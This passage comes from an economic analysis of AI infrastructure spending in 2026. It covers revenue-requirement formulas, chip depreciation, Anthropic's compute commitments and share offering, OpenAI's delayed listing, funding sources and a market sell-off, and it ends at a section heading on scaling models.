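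Competition could still push the margin down. Amodei compares AI to cloud computing, where entry is so expensive that three or four companies share the market and keep a moderate profit. He thinks models differ more than cloud services do, which should help their developers charge more. The comparison is weaker where open-weight models are good enough, because a new seller then needs chips but no research budget. Amodei concedes that AI able to build new models by itself could remove the barrier to entry, though he doesn't expect that until much later.

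Anthropic's figures suggest that holding research and development spending steady would be far more attractive than ending it. If the company had kept this spending at the first half's average of about $4.9 billion a quarter, third-quarter revenue would have left about $6 billion for overheads and profit, assuming a 66% margin. It would also have continued to release new models. But if a rival tripled its own budget in the meantime, those models might no longer be good enough to maintain Anthropic's revenue.

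## The revenue needed to justify the spending

AI developers rent most of their chips, so a developer can recover what it spent on a model even if the companies that own the data centres lose money. For the industry as a whole to justify its spending, customers have to pay enough to cover the cost of running the equipment, replace it when it wears out or becomes obsolete, and give investors a return.

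If owners have invested capital K in chips and data centres, the revenue they need each year is

K·(1/n + r)/m.

Here n is the number of years the equipment stays useful and r is the yearly return investors require. The margin before depreciation, m, is the share of revenue left after subtracting running costs, such as electricity and staff, but not the cost of the equipment. Depreciation is the equipment's loss of value, which the formula spreads evenly over its useful life.

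JPMorgan expected data centres to need about $700 billion of funding in 2026, according to *AI infrastructure demands $650 billion in annual revenue for viable returns*. To earn a 10% return at a 60% margin, $700 billion of equipment has to bring in $350 billion a year if it lasts five years, and about $506 billion if it lasts three. These figures are slightly too high, because the formula applies the 10% return to the full price every year, even after the owner has recovered part of it. Treating the $700 billion as a loan repaid in equal instalments lowers the annual revenue needed to $308 billion over five years and $469 billion over three.

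Those sums cover only one year's purchases. If the industry spends $700 billion every year on equipment that lasts five years, it will eventually have $3.5 trillion of equipment in use and need $1.75 trillion a year in revenue. That is 2.5 times annual spending. In general, the multiple is (1 + n·r)/m.

### What the public estimates assumed

The best-known estimates come from David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia. *AI's $200B Question* (Cahn, 2023) started from Nvidia's sales of graphics chips, which were heading for $50 billion a year. Cahn doubled that to include energy and other data centre costs, then doubled it again so that the companies using the chips could keep half their revenue as margin. Each year of spending would therefore need $200 billion of revenue over the life of the chips. Even with deliberately generous guesses of AI revenue at ten large technology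 companies, he found a shortfall of at least $125 billion.

Nine months later, Cahn (2024), in *AI’s $600B Question*, repeated the sum with Nvidia's sales three times as high. The requirement rose to $600 billion and the gap to $500 billion. By July 2026 he put the year's spending on AI infrastructure at $1.5 trillion and the revenue needed at $3 trillion, according to Fernholz (2026), in *Can AI Answer the $3 Trillion Question?*

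Cahn left out a return for the owners of the data centres. A 10% return over five years would raise his multiple from two to three, and the $600 billion to about $900 billion. He was less reliable on supply. In 2024 he thought the chip shortage had almost ended, but in 2026 Anthropic still described itself as short of compute. His firm invests in start-ups that buy computing power, so it gains if other investors build too much and the price of that power falls. He discloses this, and both essays end by inviting founders to contact him.

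The consultancy Bain used a different method and reached a higher multiple. Bain's *How Can We Meet AI's Insatiable Demand for Compute Power?* (2025) estimated that the data centres needed by 2030 would cost $500 billion a year. Bain considered capital spending of about a quarter of revenue sustainable for cloud companies, so that cost would require $2 trillion of annual revenue. Companies could supply $1.2 trillion by moving all their in-house computing budgets to the cloud and reinvesting the savings from using AI in sales, marketing, customer support and research, but the other $800 billion would have to come from elsewhere. The headline of Bain's *$2 trillion in new revenue needed to fund AI's scaling trend* (2025) is therefore misleading, because more than half of the money could come from existing budgets and savings.

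The size of Bain's gap depends almost entirely on the assumed ratio of revenue to spending. At the formula's multiple of 2.5, $500 billion of annual spending requires $1.25 trillion in revenue, only $50 billion more than the $1.2 trillion Bain thought companies could find. Even that small gap is too optimistic, because in-house budgets also pay for payroll systems, databases and other ordinary computing that companies would still have to pay for in the cloud. Bain sells advice to the executives who make these investment decisions, and it warned them against building too little as well as too much.

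JPMorgan's November 2025 estimate is much lower. The bank calculated that a 10% return would require about $650 billion of revenue a year, or roughly $35 a month from every iPhone user. The article on its analysis links this figure to more than $5 trillion of investment over five years. But a 10% return on $5 trillion is $500 billion, which would leave only $150 billion a year to run the data centres and replace the chips. The formula gives $2.5 trillion a year if the assets last five years, and $2 trillion even if two-fifths of the money went into buildings and power equipment that last 20 years.

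J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *How is AI being monetized* instead describes the $650 billion as the revenue needed on "current AI investments". That makes more sense, because the formula gives exactly $650 billion for a stock of $1.3 trillion, or nearly two years of spending at the 2026 rate. The figure should therefore not be used as the revenue needed to justify the whole build-out to 2030. According to Estrada's *What bubble?* (2026), JPMorgan has since raised its estimate of that build-out to $5.5 trillion, including $4.1 trillion of debt. A bank that earns fees from arranging debt benefits from a low revenue requirement, although JPMorgan's asset managers did call $650 billion a high bar.

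| Estimate | Spending per year | Revenue needed per year | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion question, 2023 | $100 billion | $200 billion | 2 |
| $600 billion question, 2024 | $300 billion | $600 billion | 2 |
| Bain, 2025 | $500 billion | $2 trillion | 4 |
| JPMorgan, 2025, if applied to $5 trillion | $1 trillion | $650 billion | 0.65 |
| Formula, five-year life | $700 billion | $1.75 trillion | 2.5 |

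*The economics of AI scale*, by the bond manager PIMCO, estimates that the planned US capacity corresponds to 4.9 billion monthly users, who would bring in about $1.2 trillion a year if each paid $20 a month. PIMCO notes that over half the world's population would have to be users, unless software agents make up much of the demand.

### How long AI chips stay useful

These calculations depend heavily on how long chips stay useful, and nobody has yet run today's chips long enough to find out. Cahn argued in 2024 that investors overestimated how well chips would hold their value. Nvidia's next chip, the B100, was expected to perform 2.5 times as well as the H100 and cost 25% more. The same work would then cost half as much, and anyone renting out an H100 would have to cut the price to compete. Cahn pointed out that railways don't face this problem, because track doesn't improve that much from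 one year to the next.

In November 2025, the investor Michael Burry accused the largest cloud companies of overstating their profits by spreading the cost of chips over too many years, even though Nvidia released new products every two or three years. Burry had bet against Nvidia's shares, so he stood to gain if other investors agreed. Depreciation on $700 billion of equipment is $140 billion a year over five years and $233 billion a year over three, although the cash spent is the same.

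Cahn's argument is compatible with the usual reply that an old chip can still earn money by serving simpler models after newer chips have taken over training. Suppose a chip runs for five years, but its rent falls 29% a year because a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute as the year before. Its owner collects 78% of the five-year rent in the first three years. To earn a 10% return on $700 billion at a 60% margin, the equipment would have to bring in about $509 billion in its first year and $132 billion in its fifth. The first-year figure is almost the same as the formula gives for chips that last only three years.

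Rents don't have to fall that fast while compute is scarce. The short-term capacity Anthropic bought in the third quarter of 2026 cost significantly more than its long-term contracts, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). That supports the case for longer chip lives, but only while the shortage lasts. Prices can also fall within months. In July, the newsletter that carried Fernholz's article cited a report that graphics chip prices were falling as supply broadened.

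Lenders have been unwilling to rely on resale value alone. In a $63 billion deal announced in October 2026, a new company will borrow money, buy Google-designed chips from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom must cover any shortfall between the chips' sale price and 72.5% of the outstanding amount, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026). Broadcom could owe up to about $43 billion. An analyst at the ratings agency KBRA considers these chips harder to lease to someone else than Nvidia's, because fewer customers can use them. If its first customer goes bankrupt, a chip can therefore lose its value well before it stops working.

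### What customers were paying in late 2026

Anthropic has published the most recent accounts. It took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*, or about $68 billion a year at that rate. Its revenue over the previous twelve months was about half that, roughly $35 billion, based on the figures of more than $6.6 million per employee and about 5,300 employees in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). An auditor has to check the annual accounts in a US prospectus, but usually not the quarterly figures.

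OpenAI's latest audited revenue is $13.07 billion, for 2025. Most other figures for the company are annualised rates, which multiply revenue from the latest month or quarter to estimate a full year and often come from executives or unnamed sources. They can easily mislead. Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s* (2025) listed projected 2025 revenue of $20 billion for OpenAI and $7 billion for Anthropic. Both companies' accounts later showed about a third less, with Anthropic's revenue at nearly $4.6 billion (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*).

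The cloud companies' contribution is even harder to estimate, because much of their AI revenue is what AI developers pay them for computing. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's compute expenses rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, which implies a total of about $18.8 billion, or $57 for every $100 of revenue. When a customer pays Anthropic $100, a cloud company may therefore record $57 of it again as its own revenue, and Nvidia may record part of that a third time when the cloud company buys chips.

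Resold models can also lead to counting the same money twice. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude through their marketplaces, which brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* (2026). Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and the marketplace's fee as an expense. Its fees to partners were $2.7 billion higher than in the first half of 2025, so at least a sixth of its revenue went to them. To avoid double counting, one can add the cloud companies' sales of their own models and what they charge customers outside the AI industry, but not their marketplace fees or the rent they collect from Anthropic.

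S&P Global's *AI infrastructure results in 2025 top expectations, forecast upgraded* (2026) reports $337 billion of AI infrastructure revenue for 2025. This figure measures sales of chips, storage, networking equipment and security tools, so it is closer to the cost that customers have to cover and doesn't belong in the total.

The cloud companies' profits are no better a guide, because they include gains and losses on stakes in AI companies as well as income from customers. In the third quarter of 2025, Amazon recorded a $9.5 billion gain because its stake in Anthropic had risen in value, while Microsoft subtracted $3.1 billion for its share of OpenAI's losses, according to NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions*.

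If OpenAI's revenue now matches Anthropic's, which is a generous assumption, the two together take in about $136 billion a year. That is 39% of the $350 billion in annual revenue needed to justify a single year's equipment spending. The revenue needed is probably higher, because the $350 billion assumes a 60% margin, which is too optimistic for Anthropic. In the first half of 2026, staff, partner fees and other costs besides compute took 49% of its revenue, leaving at most 51% for electricity, chips and data centres. At a 50% margin, the $700 billion of equipment would require $420 billion in revenue a year.

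The companies may still recover the money. Google and Meta also use AI chips to improve search and advertising, and that revenue is not in the $136 billion. Equipment bought in 2026 will also earn most of its money later. If both developers' revenue kept growing 47% a quarter, as Anthropic's did in the third quarter, they would reach $420 billion in about nine months. But JPMorgan expects the largest cloud companies to spend over $1.1 trillion in 2027, which would raise the required revenue by another $660 billion a year at the same margin.

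### How much compute Anthropic has ordered

In the autumn of 2026, newspapers published totals for Anthropic's compute commitments that ranged from $518 billion to almost $900 billion. The company signed new contracts in those weeks, but most of the difference comes from what each total includes.

| Total | Where it comes from | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | Confidential draft prospectus, reported 29 September | Six partners, including the maximum for one contract that is largely cancellable |
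| $542–567 billion | Public prospectus, 26 October | $417 billion of agreements made since the end of 2025, plus an estimated $125–150 billion of Google chips |
| $782–807 billion | Journalists' sums from the same prospectus | Every deal with a stated amount, adding minimums, maximums and estimates together |
| $895.4 billion | Amended prospectus, 2 November | Purchase commitments and leases through 2045, without the estimate for Google chips or a deal with AMD |

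According to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026), about 80% of the $518 billion is under contracts that Anthropic can't cancel or has to pay for regardless of use. This matches the individual deals, since Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the Broadcom leases account for about $414 billion. The remaining $104 billion or so consists of up to $84.5 billion for Elon Musk's xAI, most of which Anthropic could cancel with 90 days' notice, and about $20 billion for AMD's chips.

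The second total appears in UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) explains the third: Anthropic blanked out its total in the first public version of the prospectus, so journalists had to add up the deals themselves. By then the maximum for xAI had grown to $120.5 billion, and the prospectus listed further deals with the computing companies Nscale and Lambda. The Indian Express (2026) cautions that some of these agreements are conditional and that Anthropic may spend less.

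Anthropic's own figure of $895.4 billion is larger than the journalists' sum, even though it excludes $125–150 billion of Google chips and more than $20 billion for AMD. Without those two items, the journalists' sum falls to about $637 billion. The $258 billion difference presumably comes mostly from deals that the prospectus doesn't describe individually, such as data-centre leases that run into the 2040s. If Anthropic also went ahead with the excluded deals, it would spend over $1 trillion.

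A take-or-pay contract requires the buyer to pay whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic hasn't said what share of the $895.4 billion falls under such terms. Its deals with Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft clearly do, except in the event of a default or serious breach, and they total about $437 billion, or 49%. If every contract except xAI's were take-or-pay, the share would be about 87%. The true share is probably somewhat lower than that, because Nscale bills Anthropic only for capacity it delivers, and $34.9 billion of the Lambda deal can lapse if Lambda doesn't secure a site in time.

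Anthropic expects to incur $69.8 billion of the total in the twelve months after September 2026 and a cumulative $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. The difference averages about $116 billion a year from late 2027 to 2030. Tom's Hardware reached a similar figure, $103 billion a year, for the five largest deals alone. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent 55% of its revenue on compute and made a small operating loss. At that ratio, it would need about $211 billion of revenue a year to support $116 billion of compute spending, roughly three times its annualized third-quarter revenue.

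### Ordering for growth that may come late

Anthropic orders most of its compute 12 to 18 months ahead because chips and data centres take a year or more to deliver. Suppliers also want a firm commitment because they or their partners often borrow to build, and lenders want assurance that someone will rent the capacity. Most of Anthropic's customers have made no such commitment, and about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by use.

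Amodei has said that the company would go bankrupt if he is "off by a year" about growth, or if revenue grows fivefold instead of tenfold. For example, a company with $10 billion of revenue might expect $100 billion next year and order $50 billion of compute to meet that demand.

| What happens to revenue | Revenue next year | Left after paying for compute |
|---|---|---|
| Grows tenfold, as planned | $100 billion | $50 billion |
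| Grows fivefold | $50 billion | Nothing |
| Growth comes a year late | $10 billion | −$40 billion |

Fivefold growth, which would be extraordinary for almost any other company, leaves nothing here to pay staff. The further ahead the company orders, the larger the shortfall. If a company plans for revenue to grow by a factor of g each year and it grows by a factor of h instead, revenue after T years is (h/g)^T of the plan. With fivefold growth instead of tenfold, revenue is 50% of the plan after one year, 35% after 18 months and 25% after two years.

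Ordering too little capacity is also costly, because the company has to turn customers away or buy expensive capacity at short notice. Suppose an extra dollar of capacity would earn $2.08 if customers needed it, the average for Anthropic's compute in the second quarter of 2026, and there were no other costs. Ordering it would be profitable on average if the chance of needing it was above 48%. At the third quarter's $1.72, the chance would have to be above 58%. But this calculation gives equal weight to a dollar lost and a dollar gained. A company that goes bankrupt also loses all later profits, so it should order less than the calculation suggests.

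Anthropic's actual orders look more cautious than those in Amodei's example. If its revenue stayed at the third quarter's level and its costs other than compute stayed at 49% of revenue, it would have about $35 billion a year to pay for compute. That would be about $35 billion too little in the first year and $82 billion a year too little after that. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and bank credit lines, and it raised more than $107 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut*. This money would cover the shortfall until about the middle of 2030, if the banks kept the credit lines open and Anthropic signed no more contracts. It could last longer if Anthropic cancelled xAI's capacity.

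OpenAI took a much larger risk relative to its size. In late 2025 it had $1.4 trillion of commitments and about $20 billion of annualised revenue, a ratio of 70 to one, compared with about 13 to one at Anthropic a year later. At the time, OpenAI forecast an operating loss of $74 billion for 2028, about three-quarters of its expected revenue for that year.

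## Who supplies the money and what makes them stop

Investors pay for data centres long before the models trained in them earn anything, so scaling can stop when investors' expectations change, even if the next model would have repaid its cost.

Funding can also stop because investors lose confidence in one another. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion, returns $13 billion if finished, and is worth nothing half-built. Two investors would each contribute $5 billion and receive $6.5 billion. The first should pay only if she thinks there is at least a 77% chance that the second will pay too (5 ÷ 6.5). If she puts the chance at 70%, she keeps her money and the data centre isn't built, even though the revenue expected from a finished one hasn't changed.

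Large technology companies, which invest their own cash, are the AI funders most willing to wait for a return. Shareholders, lenders and suppliers provide the rest of the money, and each group has its own reasons to stop.

### Cash from older businesses

Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were on track to spend more than $700 billion on capital investment in 2026, according to TechCentral.ie. Until recently they paid for most of this with profits from businesses such as advertising and online retail. Their managers can spend this money without outside approval, as long as they believe that falling behind would cost more than overspending. *Investor scrutiny of the AI spending boom is rising* (Subhani, 2026) reports that they still believe this.

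This source runs low when the older business weakens or when AI spending outgrows it. Free cash flow is the cash a company has left after paying its running costs and capital expenditure. In the third quarter of 2026 it was negative at three of the four companies, according to Singh's *Is the AI investment boom losing steam*. Amazon was short by nearly $35 billion, Alphabet by about $9 billion and Meta by about $2 billion, while Microsoft had $18.6 billion left over. Together the four spent about $28 billion more than their operations brought in.

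In the quarter that ended in September, Alphabet's operations brought in $42.3 billion, and it spent $51.4 billion on capital projects. The $9.1 billion shortfall makes its finances look somewhat worse than they were, because it also paid a $5.2 billion European fine that quarter. Alphabet ended the quarter with $265.1 billion in cash and securities, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026), enough to cover the same shortfall every quarter for seven years. But if capital spending rose by half and operating cash flow stayed the same, the shortfall would be about $35 billion a quarter and would use up those reserves in less than two years.

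Alphabet's advertising revenue grew 11% but missed analysts' expectations by $1.41 billion, according to CNA's *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens*. Christopher Low of FHN Financial told AFP that investors were worried partly because AI-assisted search is better at avoiding advertisements. If they are right, AI could weaken the business that pays for much of Alphabet's AI spending.

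### Shareholders

Shareholders can wait years for a profit if they expect a large one. They can sell their shares to someone else but can't ask the company for their money back, so a fall in the share price doesn't take away cash the company has already raised. It does mean the company must sell more shares to raise the same amount next time.

The large technology companies now need to sell shares. Alphabet increased its share offerings to $84.75 billion in 2026, and in October Meta announced plans to raise up to $95 billion, according to Reuters' *Meta eyes record $95 billion equity raise to fund AI infrastructure push* (2026). Meta's plan includes $22.5 billion of ordinary shares and $12.5 billion of preferred shares that later convert into ordinary ones. The remaining $60 billion is less certain, because Meta would sell those shares gradually from early 2027 and has not settled the terms.

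A lower share price matters much more to a company that has to sell a large part of itself to raise money. Alphabet's shares fell 13% after its results, erasing about $500 billion of market value and leaving roughly $3.3 trillion. At that value, its $84.75 billion of offerings equals about 2.5% of the company. A start-up that planned to sell a fifth of itself would have to sell a quarter to raise the same amount if investors valued it 20% lower.

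Goldman Sachs thinks shareholders want large technology companies to explain where they have an advantage in AI, how long the heavy investment will last and what it will return over two to five years. Several of these questions remain largely unanswered, according to Asianet Newsable's *Investors Seek Clarity on AI Investment Returns and Tech Strategy* (2026).

### Lenders and landlords

A lender earns the same interest whether a model succeeds modestly or spectacularly, so it cares mainly about whether the borrower can repay. If it doubts this, it charges more or refuses to renew the loan.

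Investors can insure against default with a credit default swap, a contract that pays out if the borrower fails to repay. The annual price roughly equals the yearly chance of default multiplied by the share of the debt that the lender would lose:

s ≈ p·ℓ.

The table uses Singh's prices from the end of October and assumes that lenders would lose 60% of their money in a default.

| Borrower | Yearly cost of insuring $10 million | Implied chance of default per year |
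|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $84,000 | 1.4% |
| Broadcom | $175,400 | 2.9% |
| SpaceX | $266,500 | 4.4% |

These percentages are probably too high, because sellers of insurance also charge for bearing the risk. But insurance prices rose further in November, reaching records for Oracle, Alphabet, SpaceX and CoreWeave, according to Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*.

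CoreWeave is a neocloud, a company that rents out specialised AI computing capacity and borrows heavily to build it. By 25 November its bonds due in 2031 yielded almost 18%, about 13 percentage points above the yield on ten-year US government debt. By the same formula, investors were pricing in a chance of default of up to about 22% a year.

Higher borrowing costs affect a neocloud far more than they affect Alphabet. If equipment lasts five years and the margin is 60%, an owner that pays 18% for capital instead of 10% needs about 27% more revenue. One extra percentage point, which is more than the whole cost of insuring Alphabet's debt in October, raises the revenue needed by only about 3%. Expensive credit can therefore stop a neocloud from building while the largest companies continue.

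Technology companies also rent assets that somebody else finances. Funds managed by BlackRock own 80% of Meta's planned data centre in El Paso, and Meta owns the rest, according to ANI's *Meta targets up to USD 95 billion in capital offerings* (2026). An affiliate of the investment firm Apollo will buy chips and servers and lease them to SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, for about $40 billion in principal payments. Singh cites a Nikkei Asia study that put the off-balance-sheet commitments of Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle at $1.65 trillion, up eightfold in about four years and more than their reported debt of about $1.35 trillion. Leasing spreads out the cost of a data centre, but the tenant has to keep paying even if demand falls.

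### Suppliers who invest in their customers

Chipmakers and cloud companies also invest in the companies that buy from them. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares in a private sale alongside its public offering, according to The Korea Times. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom expressed nonbinding interest in buying up to $5 billion of Meta's shares, according to Qazinform's *Meta plans massive $95 billion fundraising drive for AI* (2026).

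A supplier can profit from an investment that would lose money for an outside investor. Suppose it invests $10 billion in a customer, which spends the money on chips that cost the supplier $3 billion to make. The supplier has then spent a net $3 billion for shares priced at $10 billion. If those shares turn out to be worth only $4 billion, it still makes $1 billion. Its willingness to invest is therefore weaker evidence of the customer's value than an outside investor's. The advantage disappears during a shortage, when the supplier could have sold the same chips to another customer for cash.

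Suppliers mainly need to see future orders to keep investing. They are an unreliable source of money in a downturn because their own income depends on AI spending. If orders fall, they have less to invest just as their customers find it harder to raise money elsewhere.

### The sell-off of October and November 2026

In August the European Central Bank published a blog post arguing, based on research into past technological revolutions, that a correction in share prices was likely but hard to time. The technology-heavy Nasdaq composite reached a record on 6 October, and AI shares began to fall soon afterwards.

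The third-quarter results made the fall worse. The Nasdaq 100, which covers the exchange's largest non-financial companies, lost 6.7% in October, its worst month since March 2025. Alphabet's shares had their worst day since the company listed in 2004, although its cloud revenue had more than doubled to $30.7 billion.

The S&P 500 fell 4.4% on 5 November, after Democrats won the midterm elections and voters backed limits on data centres, according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026). An index of chipmakers fell as much as 11.2%. UBS estimated that construction pauses could put at risk about 30% of the US data-centre capacity expected in 2028, according to *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (Reuters, 2026). CoreWeave's shares fell 12%, even though a shortage of new data centres should make existing ones more valuable. One plausible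 reason is that its investors were mostly paying for data centres it had not yet built.

By 25 November the chip index had fallen more than 43% from its June record, and the Nasdaq 100 was briefly 20% below its October high, according to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026). Good results no longer lifted share prices. Shares in the server maker HPE fell 16% after it raised its revenue forecast, and Dell's fell after it raised its forecasts for the third time that year.

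It is hard to say how much of this came from doubts about AI. The election brought the prospect of tighter regulation, US inflation had risen, and the government had just announced new tariffs. Nvidia's chief executive had also left and returned within weeks. According to The Irish Times' *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks* (2026), Derek Halpenny of the Japanese bank MUFG thought the real problem was higher interest rates, which made investors doubt whether companies could sustain their financing. If he is right, investors who still believe in AI's eventual revenue could stop paying for new data centres.

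### Anthropic's share offering

Anthropic sold shares to the public while other companies were postponing their listings because of the unsettled market. In October, some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week after it disclosed some of its finances, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026).

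The offering still sold well. On 18 November Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83 each, above the initial range of $70 to $78. The company sold 956 million of them and existing shareholders sold the rest. The banks then used their option to buy another 147 million, according to the closing notice from Anthropic (2026), which brought the offering to $93.5 billion. Excluding the existing shareholders' part and including the private sale to suppliers, Anthropic raised about $117.6 billion before fees. Newspapers first reported $107 billion, which left out the banks' option.

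Some buyers had not judged Anthropic's prospects for themselves. Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares for private individuals, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026). The analytics firm Intropic expected funds that track a share index to buy up to 30% by the end of the year. These funds buy whatever joins the index, whether or not they think the company will earn back the cost of its data centres.

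Trading began on 19 November. The shares rose to $115.10, fell below the offering price within a week and then recovered to a record on 3 December, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*.

| | Share price | Value at 13.3 billion shares | Value at 18.1 billion shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offering price, 18 November | $83.00 | $1.11 trillion | $1.50 trillion |
| High on the first day, 19 November | $115.10 | $1.54 trillion | $2.08 trillion |
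| Low, 25 November | $73.85 | $0.99 trillion | $1.33 trillion |
| Record, 3 December | $122.18 | $1.63 trillion | $2.21 trillion |

News reports gave very different valuations of Anthropic for the same few days. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) put it at $1.5 trillion, which implies about 18.1 billion shares. *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) put it at just over $1.3 trillion the next day, when the share price was higher, which implies about 13.3 billion. The larger count presumably includes shares that employees and holders of convertible notes can still claim. Reported valuations fell by half, from $2 trillion on the first day to $1 trillion six days later, while the share price fell by about a third.

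The price then rose 65% in eight days, although Anthropic had published no new quarterly results. Such swings are weak evidence of whether its data centres will be profitable, but they affect how cheaply Anthropic can raise more money. To raise another $10 billion, it would have had to sell about 135 million shares at the lowest price, compared with 82 million at the record high.

Amodei told CNBC that he hoped Anthropic would eventually earn an investment-grade credit rating and borrow as well. Its cash flow should help. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, after losing $1.5 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). The net loss of $80.7 billion for the same period is misleading, because $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge for the rising value of the convertible notes.

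### OpenAI's delayed listing

OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, and investors expected it to list that year. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was delaying the listing because of concerns about AI safety (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*).

By December the company, which had raised $122 billion earlier in the year, was also having trouble raising money privately. It had sought $30 billion in September at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, then lowered its target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and gave investors more time. The Financial Times reported that it was struggling to raise even that much and had postponed the listing to the first half of 2027, according to UDN's *傳OpenAI募資受阻 IPO延至明年上半年*. These difficulties would have made a listing harder anyway, but they don't show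 that Altman's reason was a pretext, because he gave it before they became public.

OpenAI's revenue had also stopped growing. Annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's internal forecast, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). People familiar with the matter blamed the weak reception of its GPT-6.2 model. A single disappointing model thus made investors more worried about a company with hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments.

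OpenAI ended September with more than $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough to cover almost two and a half years of operating losses at that quarter's rate of about $13.5 billion. The money would last somewhat longer because part of the loss is employee share awards, which use no cash. But OpenAI has committed to about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, which is 15 times its annualised revenue. Anthropic's commitments to the end of 2030 are about 6.6 times its annualised revenue, so OpenAI needs much faster growth than Anthropic to pay for its commitments.

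The two companies also compete for the same investors. One investor in both told the Financial Times that OpenAI was the biggest loser from Anthropic's offering. Anyone who wants to own part of a frontier developer can now buy Anthropic's shares and sell them the next day, while OpenAI's investors have to wait for a listing. Borrowing instead would be expensive for OpenAI because it has no rating from a major credit agency.

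### Whether circular investment hides weak demand

Critics worry that money circulates between AI companies and their suppliers. If Nvidia invests in a developer that spends the money on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia's revenue rises even though no customer outside the industry has bought anything. Investors who take that revenue as a sign of demand may then pay for more data centres.

This description fits Anthropic poorly up to September 2026. In the first nine months of that year, its customers paid it about $33.2 billion, well above its compute bill. The $26 billion from its suppliers didn't arrive until November, so it can't have produced that revenue. Earlier investments by Amazon and Google helped Anthropic build its models, but the revenue still depended on customers buying them.

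Those buyers are mostly outside the circle. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces, but its five largest customers account for only about a quarter, so it evidently doesn't count each marketplace as one customer. Even if all five were suppliers or investors, the other customers would have paid about $25 billion. More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, each spent at least $100,000 on Claude in a year. That is wide use but not necessarily much revenue, since 250 companies paying the minimum would bring in only $25 million. Some customers are AI start-ups that pay with their own investors' money, so demand could fall if that funding stopped.

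The criticism may become more accurate in the coming year. The suppliers' $26 billion would pay for up to 37% of the compute commitments that Anthropic expects to incur in the twelve months after September. Growth at those suppliers will then be weaker evidence of outside demand, as is already true of growth at some cloud companies.

OpenAI depends more on investors. It has annualised revenue of about $50 billion and an operating loss of $13.5 billion a quarter, so its customers cover roughly half its costs. Its revenue does not yet cover the computing it uses. OpenAI is a major customer of Oracle and Nvidia, so some of their revenue also depends on its ability to raise money.

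### Spending plans for 2027

None of the four large technology companies announced a spending cut with its third-quarter results. Alphabet said its capital expenditure would rise significantly in 2027, from $195–205 billion in 2026. Analysts expect its free cash flow to stay negative until the quarter ending in September 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026).

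Meta (2026) raised the lower end of its 2026 forecast, making the range $135–145 billion. It gave no figure for 2027. Still, its finance chief, Susan Li, said that winning more users for Muse, Meta's AI agent, would require "significant investment", according to Freedom Bunker's *META Erases Most Afterhours Gains* (2026). She also expected Meta to make its computing more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, so costs need not rise as fast as use. Amazon and Microsoft signalled that they would keep spending on data centres and chips, and Low expected Amazon to need more debt to do so.

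These plans show that the largest companies had not decided to spend less after share prices fell in October. All four reported before the worst of the sell-off in November, so the plans don't show how they reacted to it. Much of the spending would be hard to stop quickly. Meta has future commitments of $825 billion and Alphabet of more than $1 trillion, five to six times what each expects to invest in 2026. If the sell-off does lead to cuts, neoclouds that can no longer borrow cheaply will probably cut first. The largest companies would probably start by placing fewer new orders for 2028 and later.

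## Economic models of when to stop scaling

When Alphabet or Meta sets its capital spending for 2027, it is judging how much more compute would still earn back its price. Economists treat this as a maximisation problem. A developer chooses the amount of compute C that makes

V(C) − pC

as large as possible. Here p is the price of a unit of compute, and V(C) is what a model trained with that much compute will earn over its life, after the cost of serving customers. The developer should keep adding compute until the next unit adds no more than p to V.

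### Three shapes of value

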